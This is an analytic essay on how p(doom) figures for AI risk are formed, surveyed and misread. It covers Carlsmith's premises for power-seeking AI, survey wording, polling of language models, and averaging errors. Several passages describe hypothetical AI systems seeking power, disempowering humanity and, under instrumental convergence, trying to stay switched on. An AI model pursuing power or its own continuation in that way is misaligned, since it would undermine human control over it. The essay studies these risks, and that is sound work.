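Suppose four people independently estimate the risk from AI. Frances, who is famous, arrives at 60%, and the other three arrive at 10% each, so the average is 22.5%. The three then hear Frances interviewed and move halfway toward her, to 35%, while she hasn't heard of them and stays at 60%. A journalist who now asks all four gets an average of about 41%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The weight of Frances's original estimate in the average has risen from 25% to 62.5%, because it now counts fully in her own answer and at half weight in each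 of the other three.

If all four had heard each other's opinions and weighted them equally, they would all say 22.5%. The average would be correct, but the journalist might take their agreement as strong confirmation. The journalist also wouldn't see the disagreement between 10% and 60%, and so might not ask why they differed.

Figures in published lists are likely to overlap because some people base their estimates partly on other people's. Axios set Hinton's 10–20% beside figures from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. Fortune reported that when Hinton gave his range in April 2025, he said he was agreeing with Musk. Hinton may have reached the same range separately, but outsiders can't tell how much Musk or Amodei influenced it, so the three figures can't be assumed to be independent. Less well-known people defer to others too. One commenter on an online forum, who put existential risk from AI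 this century at around 5%, said they partly deferred "at a discount" to people who know a great deal about AI and give high estimates. Averaging that 5% with the experts' own numbers would count the experts' views twice.

Combining opinions therefore requires independent impressions, or at least knowing who has listened to whom, and interviewers rarely ask about this. For example, when Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", he might have been comparing it with either of his two figures from 2024. It is well below the first and at the low end of the second.

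### Joseph Carlsmith's six premises

A person can also calculate a p(doom) by breaking the route to disaster into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. The best-known example is Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and made public in April 2021. He asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from humanity because of problems with their objectives, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

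Carlsmith's report is about what he calls APS systems, which are AIs with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans.

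Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The steps therefore don't need to be independent of each other, because by the definition of conditional probability

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and so on for longer chains.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
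| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems meet situations in which they do seek power, with a high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
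| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had since risen to more than 10%. Both figures still circulate, although he abandoned the 5% estimate a year after publishing it.

Changing only the third premise from 40% to 90% would more than double the product, to 11.6%. Raising every probability in the table by ten points (five for the last, which can't exceed 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering every one by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could explain why they believe that strong incentives to build such systems are 80% likely and not 70% or 90%, but differences of that size in all six steps change the total by a factor of nearly eight.

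The number of steps also affects the result. Six steps with a probability of 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Each extra step looks reasonable, but an author who divides the story more finely will tend to get a lower answer unless they raise the later probabilities enough to reflect what they would have learned from the earlier steps. That is difficult to do. The fifth premise, for example, requires estimating how likely AI is to take over entirely in a world where AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world the systems have turned out to be hard to control, which should raise the probability, but people have also had a very loud warning, which should lower it. An estimate made from the viewpoint of today's world, where neither has happened, leaves out both effects.

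The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out people using AI to start a pandemic, for instance. The third premise also excludes a takeover in a world where building well-behaved systems is only slightly harder than building dangerous ones, though that could presumably still happen. Carlsmith's 5% was therefore narrower than a broad p(doom), and someone who shared all six of his probabilities could have had a higher overall figure.

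Breaking the question into steps still helps to show where two people disagree. A reader who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can reject the third premise and keep the rest. But all six inputs are Carlsmith's credences, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. His total was as much a personal belief as Krakovna's 20%, though he had examined his much more closely and other people can check his reasoning.

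### Eleven ways to avoid doom, and 2.76%

A forum post from June 2025 works through the problem from the other side. Its author had just debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Shapira uses a list of eleven claims, and argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. The author estimated how likely the claims were to be true, taking "soon" to mean by 2040. He merged one with another, and judged that the last, that predictions of doom rest on bad methods of forming beliefs, was true but mostly irrelevant. That left nine:

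| Claim | His probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence isn't coming soon | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| People would identify and stop a misaligned AI | 20% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can learn to align superintelligence | 20% |
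| If they do, a good future follows | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |

He combined these in a flowchart and got 30.63%. Multiplying together the chances that each of the nine claims is false would have given 3.7%. That would assume doom requires all nine to be false, but some of them matter only on certain routes. For example, whether a good future follows from aligning superintelligence makes no difference if nobody manages to align it. So the same nine beliefs can produce 4% or 31% depending on how a person connects them, and the final percentage doesn't show how they were connected.

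He then multiplied his initial 30.63% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have all failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters put the risk very low, and by 0.6 because AI companies and governments behave as if they don't expect to die. The result was 2.76%. The second and third adjustments defer to other people, so 2.76% is something like an all-things-considered view, and 30.63% is his impression before that. Together the three adjustments divided his figure by about eleven. If Hinton's own impression was 50%, his two figures differ by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

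Nearly all of the final answer comes from the adjustments, which together multiply the baseline by 0.09. Even if he had been certain of doom after working through Shapira's list, his method would have given him 9%. One commenter pointed out this ceiling and suspected that he might have chosen different factors if his baseline had been different.

The ceiling results from a mistake in the arithmetic. He called the three numbers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability:

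new odds = old odds × Bayes factor, where odds = P / (1 − P).

A probability of 30.63% means odds of 0.44. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%. The correction is small in his case but much larger for someone who starts at 99%. The post's method would give them 8.9%, and the correct method would give 90%.

The 0.2 for superforecasters is also hard to defend. It relies on the skeptics' 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which left out takeovers that many people survive. A commenter who had taken part in the project put his own p(doom) at 20–30% but literal extinction below 5%. Without the 0.2 factor, the post's method gives 13.8%. Other readers thought AI developers and superforecasters shouldn't count as separate evidence. One argued that concern inside AI companies is a reason to raise the estimate, because the people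 there have an interest in believing their work is safe.

The author described the 80% in the table as "based on nothing but vibes" and said he had believed the answer was between 1% and 5% before he began. He knew that landing in the middle of that range was a warning sign. His calculation is a useful record of what he believes and why. But the two decimal places in "2.76%" suggest a measurement, and a reader who saw only that number could not tell that one debatable factor accounts for most of the difference between it and 14%.

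### A p(doom) as an ingredient

Growiec and Prettner (2026) use a formal model in *The Economics of p(doom)* to work out how much existential risk a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. The growth comes from transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. They don't try to estimate how likely doom is, and instead calibrate the size of the danger using a public list of quoted p(doom) figures.

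A simplified version shows how such a model works. Let V be the value of humanity's future if nobody builds transformative AI, and W its value if somebody does and all goes well. Extinction has a value of zero. If the AI kills everyone with probability *p*, building it is worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*) × W > V, which means *p* < 1 − V/W.

Suppose V is 100. If life can only get so good, and even vast wealth would raise W only to 110, the planner should accept no more than about a 9% risk. If wealth could make life ten times as good, W is 1,000 and the planner should accept up to 90%. The answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth adds to human welfare, a question about values and psychology on which AI experts have no special knowledge.

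Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a much fuller model. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger even when its probability is low, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if the risk can't be brought to zero. That preference reverses only if the benefit people get from consumption can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay a large amount for safety. They conclude that the world now spends far too little on it. This is a strong argument to offer people who disagree about p(doom), because the conclusion holds at 2% as well as at 50%, provided that the spending would reduce the risk.

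The model takes the probability as an input, so it can't show that any particular p(doom) is correct. It also can't correct for differences between the speakers on a public list. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, and separately define p(doom | TAI) as the probability of extinction after transformative AI arrives. The planner needs the second, so an overall figure from someone who doubts that such AI will arrive this century would understate that risk. Other people on the list meant disempowerment or didn't specify an outcome.

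Their model focuses on AI takeover and leaves out deliberate misuse and accidents, so they consider the total risk greater than the one they analyze. They also call their results conservative because many writers suggest much higher probabilities. But those writers' figures are credences, like those Hinton and Carlsmith gave. If a newspaper reported that economists had "found" a p(doom) of some percentage, it would be presenting a figure taken from a list of quotations as the result of a calculation, and people who compile such lists could then add it as a new estimate.

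### 241 language models and one survey question

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or comparable disempowerment, worded exactly as in the 2023 survey. The question includes no date or conditions. To reach the models, Kauk used OpenRouter, a platform that provides access to many companies' models.

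Each model had to give a probability, a 90% confidence range for that probability, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. On 6 November 2026 Kauk queried every model five times at each level of reasoning it offered, from none to the maximum, and averaged the repeated answers. The models had no access to the web. The 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total.

| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
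|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23 points |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Part of the difference arises because each model's entry is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Judging by how much the models' answers varied between runs, the standard deviation of single model answers would be roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

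Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by how companies train their models to behave, and he doesn't treat the 10% as an independent judgment. That would explain why the answers are so close together. The survey question and its published results may have been in the training data, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. More of the models may have drawn on polls in their reasoning, which he didn't analyze. The 10% figure would also have appeared often in their training data, since it is the median from another version of the AI Impacts question and one end of Hinton's range.

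Training on the same material makes 241 models much weaker evidence than 241 people who had thought about the question separately. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have the same correlation *r* with each other, averaging them is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With 241 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two. The true correlation between the models' errors is unknown, because nobody knows the right answer, but it is unlikely to be small when so much of their training data is the same.

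Two of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. The typical estimate rose from 7% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models process) to 13.2% for those that cost $16. And when models reasoned at the maximum level, the top of their 90% range rose by 2.7 points, although their best estimate barely moved. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models are beginning to draw on some knowledge of what they can do, but he says his data fit this idea without proving it. There are also more ordinary explanations. For example, expensive models may have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI.

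Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, so release dates don't support the idea that estimates rise as models improve. The newer models' estimates did agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for earlier ones. This could mean that models are converging on a well-founded answer, or that their developers use more of the same training data. Kauk suggests testing whether the 10% persists in models whose training data contain no published estimates. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

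The models also agreed on the cause, choosing loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never malicious use. He writes that "model outputs are not beliefs". He tested only one wording of the prompt, in English, so it isn't known how much any of these results would change with a different wording or language.

The 10% could still influence people's beliefs. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that humans don't have. Someone who asks a chatbot for a reasonable estimate, gets the answer "about 10%", and moves their own figure toward it is deferring to a summary of other people's opinions. If they then answer a survey, those opinions will be counted twice, and the survey may end up in the training data of later models.

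### What a range can mean

A range such as 10–20% looks like a more cautious version of a single number, but people use ranges for quite different purposes.

Some ranges reflect the speaker's doubt about their own estimate. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. He said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The online table that lists Paul Christiano at 50% makes this fourteen-year-old remark look recent, because it dates Legg's range to May 2025, when an editor looked up the page. Someone this uncertain still has a single overall probability. If they think the right analysis is equally likely to give 5% or 50%, they should bet as though the chance were 27.5%. The range also shows that their estimate could change a lot if they learned more.

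Other ranges cover different questions or different futures. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom. He could be sure of his figure for each definition and still give that range, and its midpoint wouldn't answer any particular question. A range can also run from the risk if governments act to the risk if they don't. The note on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against single p(doom) figures partly for this reason, and recommends giving several probabilities that each assume a different response by society. It points out that a person may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If most people mean the second and listeners assume the first, the listeners may not try to prevent a disaster that they could have stopped.

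A range can also mark the limits of what a speaker finds reasonable, as Holden Karnofsky's 10–90% did. The table gives the same range for Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, but it came from an interviewer. In 2023 the interviewer said he hadn't spent much time on his own p(doom) and guessed that it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." This was little more than polite agreement that the risk is neither small nor certain, but it has been listed as his estimate ever since.

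Hinton has used his 10–20% in several of these ways. In 2024 he gave it as a summary of other people's views. In 2026, according to *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* on the Austrian news site news.at, he placed himself between deniers who put the probability of extinction at zero and prophets of doom who put it at 99%. The article explains that his number can't really be established statistically, and is meant to convey that extinction is a serious possibility but that people will probably be fine "if we do the right thing". That condition again makes the range ambiguous, since it might be the risk if people do the right thing or his average over whatever they do.

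Hinton has also used a range to avoid giving a number. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* reproduces a 2023 interview in which he was asked to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added only that it was not inconceivable. It would make no sense to record the midpoint of that range as his estimate, but it is 50%, which Hinton himself named a year later as a good number for people who haven't got a clue.

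## How much do the wording and the people asked change the answer?

AI Impacts, the project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about the future of AI. Since 2022 it has given random groups of respondents different versions of its question about human extinction. Random groups should hold much the same views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

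### Three versions of one question

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, five conferences and a journal, and reached 18,459 of them by email. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, more people replied when offered $50, so the team offered it to everyone. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

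Half of the respondents answered a general version of the extinction question, and a quarter answered each of the other two versions. All three versions used the same outcome, extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none measures the probability of extinction alone, as Grace acknowledges.

| Words that differ | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | People asked in 2023 |
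|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so a consistent person can't give the version about loss of control a higher probability than the version about AI advances in general. Yet in both years the loss-of-control version drew the higher median and mean. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency appears only in the researchers' answers as a group.

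Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points. The two sets of answers have standard deviations of 23 and 26, so the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce) is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least 2.7 times the standard error less than 1% of the time. The 2022 groups were much smaller, but their means differed in the same direction.

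The narrower wording may draw higher answers because it describes a way for the disaster to happen. People often judge a specific scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction is *if* people can't control advanced AI. Someone who thinks people have a 40% chance of losing control, and that extinction would then be 25% likely, should answer 10%, but would answer 25% on the conditional reading. Respondents who read it that way were consistent, but they answered a different question from the one AI Impacts meant to ask.

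The medians make the effect look larger than it is. The second median is twice the first, but the second mean is only a fifth higher. Most people answer these questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump between 5% and 10%. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the version. The median is 10% when that share reaches half, and usually 5% when it falls a little short.

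AI Impacts infers in its FAQ that the median researcher, judging by the three versions of the question, puts the overall risk at 5% or more, since anyone who gives 5% within 100 years must give at least 5% for all time. By the same rule, the answers to the control question imply an overall risk of at least 10%. But the researchers asked about overall risk gave a median answer of 5%. The rule holds for people whose answers are consistent, and we can't use it to determine which of the two figures is closer to what the researchers would believe if they had seen both questions.

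Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by 1.8 points, which could well be chance. Perhaps the respondents expected nearly all of the danger to fall within that time. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, in which case the 5% is their estimate for any date, not just the next 100 years.

### Assuming that the machines arrive

Almost everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a fourth question. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

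This mean is a little over half of the 16.2% for the general version of the extinction question, although the same people answered both. One would expect it to be higher than the answers to the extinction questions, because it takes for granted the technology that makes the danger possible. The format probably explains much of the gap. Someone who is asked for a single probability can write 20% without thinking about the other 80%, while someone who fills in five boxes has to leave room for the good outcomes. Some people may also have put a future in which humans live comfortably but have lost power in the "on balance bad" box, which averaged 18%.

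Wording also changed the forecasts of when such machines will arrive. Respondents' combined forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50% by 2047. Other respondents forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Grace and colleagues find this gap surprising, since an occupation is made of tasks, and they don't know what explains it.

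The form of the question also mattered. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half estimated its probability of existing in 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A p(doom) for a given date depends partly on when the speaker expects such machines, so the form of an earlier question about timing could shift it too.

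### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the researchers answered in December 2024. The median answer to the general question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered, and the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

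The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. A median can double when very few people change their answers. If 51 people in a group of 100 answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 then switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.1 points. The 2024 respondents were probably somewhat more worried than those of 2023, but much less than twice as worried.

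The respondents were also different people. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

The publication date can also mislead. The researchers answered 21 months before the figures came out, but publication fell in the month when Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger gave his ">10%", so a reader could take the figures for the profession's reaction. Their 10% is not evidence of what they have concluded from the events of 2026, or that other researchers agree with Hubinger about the next ten years, because the general question has no time frame.

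The 2024 survey changes one of the comparisons in the previous section. Kauk compared the 10% median from 241 language models with the researchers' 5% median from 2023, which made the models look twice as pessimistic. In the 2024 survey, with the same wording, the researchers' median was also 10%, though their mean was still much higher than the models'.

An open question gives a different impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The people and methods were different, and the two results are compatible. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about fake news or unemployment, which they may regard as nearly certain. But a reporter could quote either number, depending on whether they wanted to show that researchers are frightened or that they aren't.

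### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found the most extreme effect of wording in a test connected to its 2022 tournament. Some college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. For example, six orders of magnitude below 5% is 1 in 20 million.

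Someone who believed the risk was 5% should have answered 5% in one format and 1 in 20 in the other, so at least one format failed to capture what people thought. Both formats could have biased the answers. A percentage box encourages whole numbers, and 1% may feel like the smallest acceptable answer. A list of freak accidents suggests that the probability should be similarly low. The test changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results don't show how much each one mattered.

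If AI researchers are open to the same influence, their 5% could really mean something tiny. Grace gives four reasons in the FAQ for doubting it:

- Someone whose real belief was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. If 5% is a confused way of writing a minuscule number, it isn't clear what those answers mean.
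- As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result. Even if it holds up, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
- People who think about AI risk a good deal will have compared it with other rare events along the way. If such comparisons reliably produced tiny numbers, these people should give lower answers. In the survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

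The first reason is the strongest, because it concerns the median directly. Grace concedes that many people who answered 0% or 1% might have meant a small fraction of a percent. Correcting those answers wouldn't change a median of 5%, because they are already below it, and would barely change the mean. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because worry about AI leads some people to think about it. People who compared the risk with lightning strikes and decided it was negligible may have stopped thinking about it, and would then have told AI Impacts that they had given it little thought.

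The test doesn't invalidate the researchers' 5%, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a percentage from one survey and odds from another. It is also some reason to think researchers would have given a lower figure in a different format, though probably not a million times lower.

### Two causes put to the same people

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions concerned the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, which is close to Nick Bostrom's idea of existential catastrophe. One question attributed this loss to humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

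The median was about 20% for the first cause and about 30% for the second. Each respondent answered both questions, so the gap doesn't come from asking different people. The two answers can also be consistent. Someone could think there is a 30% chance that AI systems ruin the future by pursuing the wrong goals, but that in a third of those cases no realistic amount of research would have helped. That person should answer 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

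Both medians are well above the 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. Bensinger's questions covered a broader outcome, which could include futures in which humans keep control but waste most of their opportunities. His respondents also worked on reducing the risk, and few people take such a job if they think the risk is tiny.

### Who gets the question, and who answers it

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

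Not knowing the arguments for danger might explain some low estimates, since learning one can raise a person's estimate, as happened to many of the newcomers at the Harvard talk. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and someone who thinks the subject is speculation has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a panel of people who know the safety literature will usually give higher figures than a panel of AI researchers in general, and "AI experts" can describe both.

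Critics of the AI Impacts surveys think they have a similar problem. When the 2023 results came out, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed this message. In the article, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who fear catastrophe. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

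That assumption can't have produced the 5%, because the three extinction questions don't include it. It is in the question with five boxes, which got the lowest mean. The headlines did exaggerate, though, by leaving out disempowerment.

The more serious worry is that the 85% of researchers who didn't reply may have held different views. Researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance made up 57.8% of respondents. If they were 1.37 times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up only half of everyone AI Impacts contacted, and with any stronger bias the true median would be below 5%. Gaps of that size aren't unusual. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and women were about 66% as likely.

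Grace replies that there was little opportunity for such a bias to develop. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few could have quit over the extinction questions. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate.

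Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject, having discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI, and their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough ceiling on the share who work on AI safety. This is convincing evidence that activists didn't skew the median, but it is weaker evidence about milder differences in attitude. Even among people who have rarely considered the question, those who find the future of AI interesting may be more willing to take a 15-minute survey about it. The true median in 2023 could have been 2% or 3%, but a figure far below that would be surprising.

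Other biases push the figures down instead. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply gave higher figures for extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Experience seems to matter a little. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents, so their median was below 5%.

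According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers are among the people closest to the most advanced systems. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12. Geoffrey Irving's 50% comes from this series, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high.

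Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented and that the people who agreed to take part were mostly those with something to say. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. An employee who thought the risk was 0.1% would have had little reason to give a filmed interview, so the interviews show that some insiders hold the views they expressed, but not how many of their colleagues share them.

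## What goes wrong when the figures are ranked or averaged?

Websites and newspapers often list p(doom) figures, sometimes in order of size. Readers then look for who gave the highest one, or work out the average. Comparing or averaging the figures makes sense only if they are answers to the same question.

### Ana and Ben

The problem is easier to see in an invented example, which can include everything the speakers believe. Ana and Ben (not the Anna and Ben who disagreed about dates) mean the same thing by advanced AI, and both think less advanced AI could not cause an existential catastrophe. Each has estimated the probability that somebody builds advanced AI by 2100, and what would happen by 2100 if they do.

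| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds advanced AI | 60% | 20% |
| If so, extinction | 10% | 30% |
| If so, permanent disempowerment without extinction | 20% | 20% |
| If so, another permanently bad future | 10% | 10% |

Ana gives the technology a 60% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, so her overall probability of extinction is 6%. Ben puts those chances at 20% and 30%, which also gives 6%. The other figures they could report can be calculated in a similar way.

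| What the figure covers | Ana | Ben | Who is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 6% | 6% | Neither |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 18% | 10% | Ana |
| Any of the three outcomes | 24% | 12% | Ana |
| Extinction, if advanced AI arrives | 10% | 30% | Ben |
| Extinction or disempowerment, if it arrives | 30% | 50% | Ben |
| Any of the three, if it arrives | 40% | 60% | Ben |

Ana could truthfully tell an interviewer that her p(doom) is 6%, 10%, 18%, 24%, 30% or 40%, depending on the question. Whether she ranks above Ben also depends on the question. They give the same probability of extinction, Ana gives twice Ben's probability of doom of any kind by 2100, and Ben gives the higher probability whenever the question begins with "if".

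An interviewer who asks only for a p(doom) gets one of Ana's six figures and one of Ben's. There are 36 possible pairs, and 30 compare answers to different questions. Ben's figure is higher in 19 pairs, Ana's is higher in 14, and three are ties. Ana and Ben give extinction the same chance, but in the most lopsided pair Ana says 6% and Ben says 60%, so a headline could call him ten times as worried.

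Equal figures can mislead too. Suppose Ana gives 10% for extinction if advanced AI arrives, and Ben gives 10% for extinction or disempowerment overall. They seem to agree, but Ana would answer Ben's question with 18%, and Ben would answer hers with 30%.

Even when two groups answer the same question, the size of the gap between them depends on the date and on how one measures it. These are the median probabilities of extinction caused by AI from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament:

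| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The experts' figure was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but eight times for 2100. The gap in percentage points, however, was more than 100 times as large for 2100 as for 2030. A writer can therefore make the groups look far apart for 2030 by quoting the ratio, or close by quoting the difference.

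### What does an average of Ana and Ben mean?

Suppose a website lists Ana's p(doom) as 24% and Ben's as 60%. Ana's figure is her estimate of the overall risk, while Ben's assumes that advanced AI arrives, so the average of 42% measures neither risk. Ben's overall estimate is 12%, and Ana's estimate assuming advanced AI arrives is 40%. Their average is therefore 18% for the overall risk and 50% for the risk if advanced AI arrives. If the website had listed Ana's 40% and Ben's 12% instead, the average would have been 26%, even though neither of them had changed their beliefs.

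Averaging the inputs separately doesn't work either. Ana and Ben's average chance that somebody builds advanced AI is 40%, and their average risk if somebody does is 50%. Multiplying these gives 20%, but the average of their overall risks is 18%. The general rule, writing *a* for each person's chance of advanced AI and *d* for the risk if it arrives, is

mean of (*a* × *d*) = mean of *a* × mean of *d* + covariance of *a* and *d*.

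The covariance is positive if people who give a high *a* also tend to give a high *d*, and negative if they tend to give a low one. Ana has the higher *a* and the lower *d*, so here it is −2 percentage points. At the Summit on Existential Security, people who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher risk estimates, so in a group like that the product of the averages would probably be too low. Multiplying the average chance of advanced AI from one survey by the average danger from another is a mistake because it leaves out the covariance.

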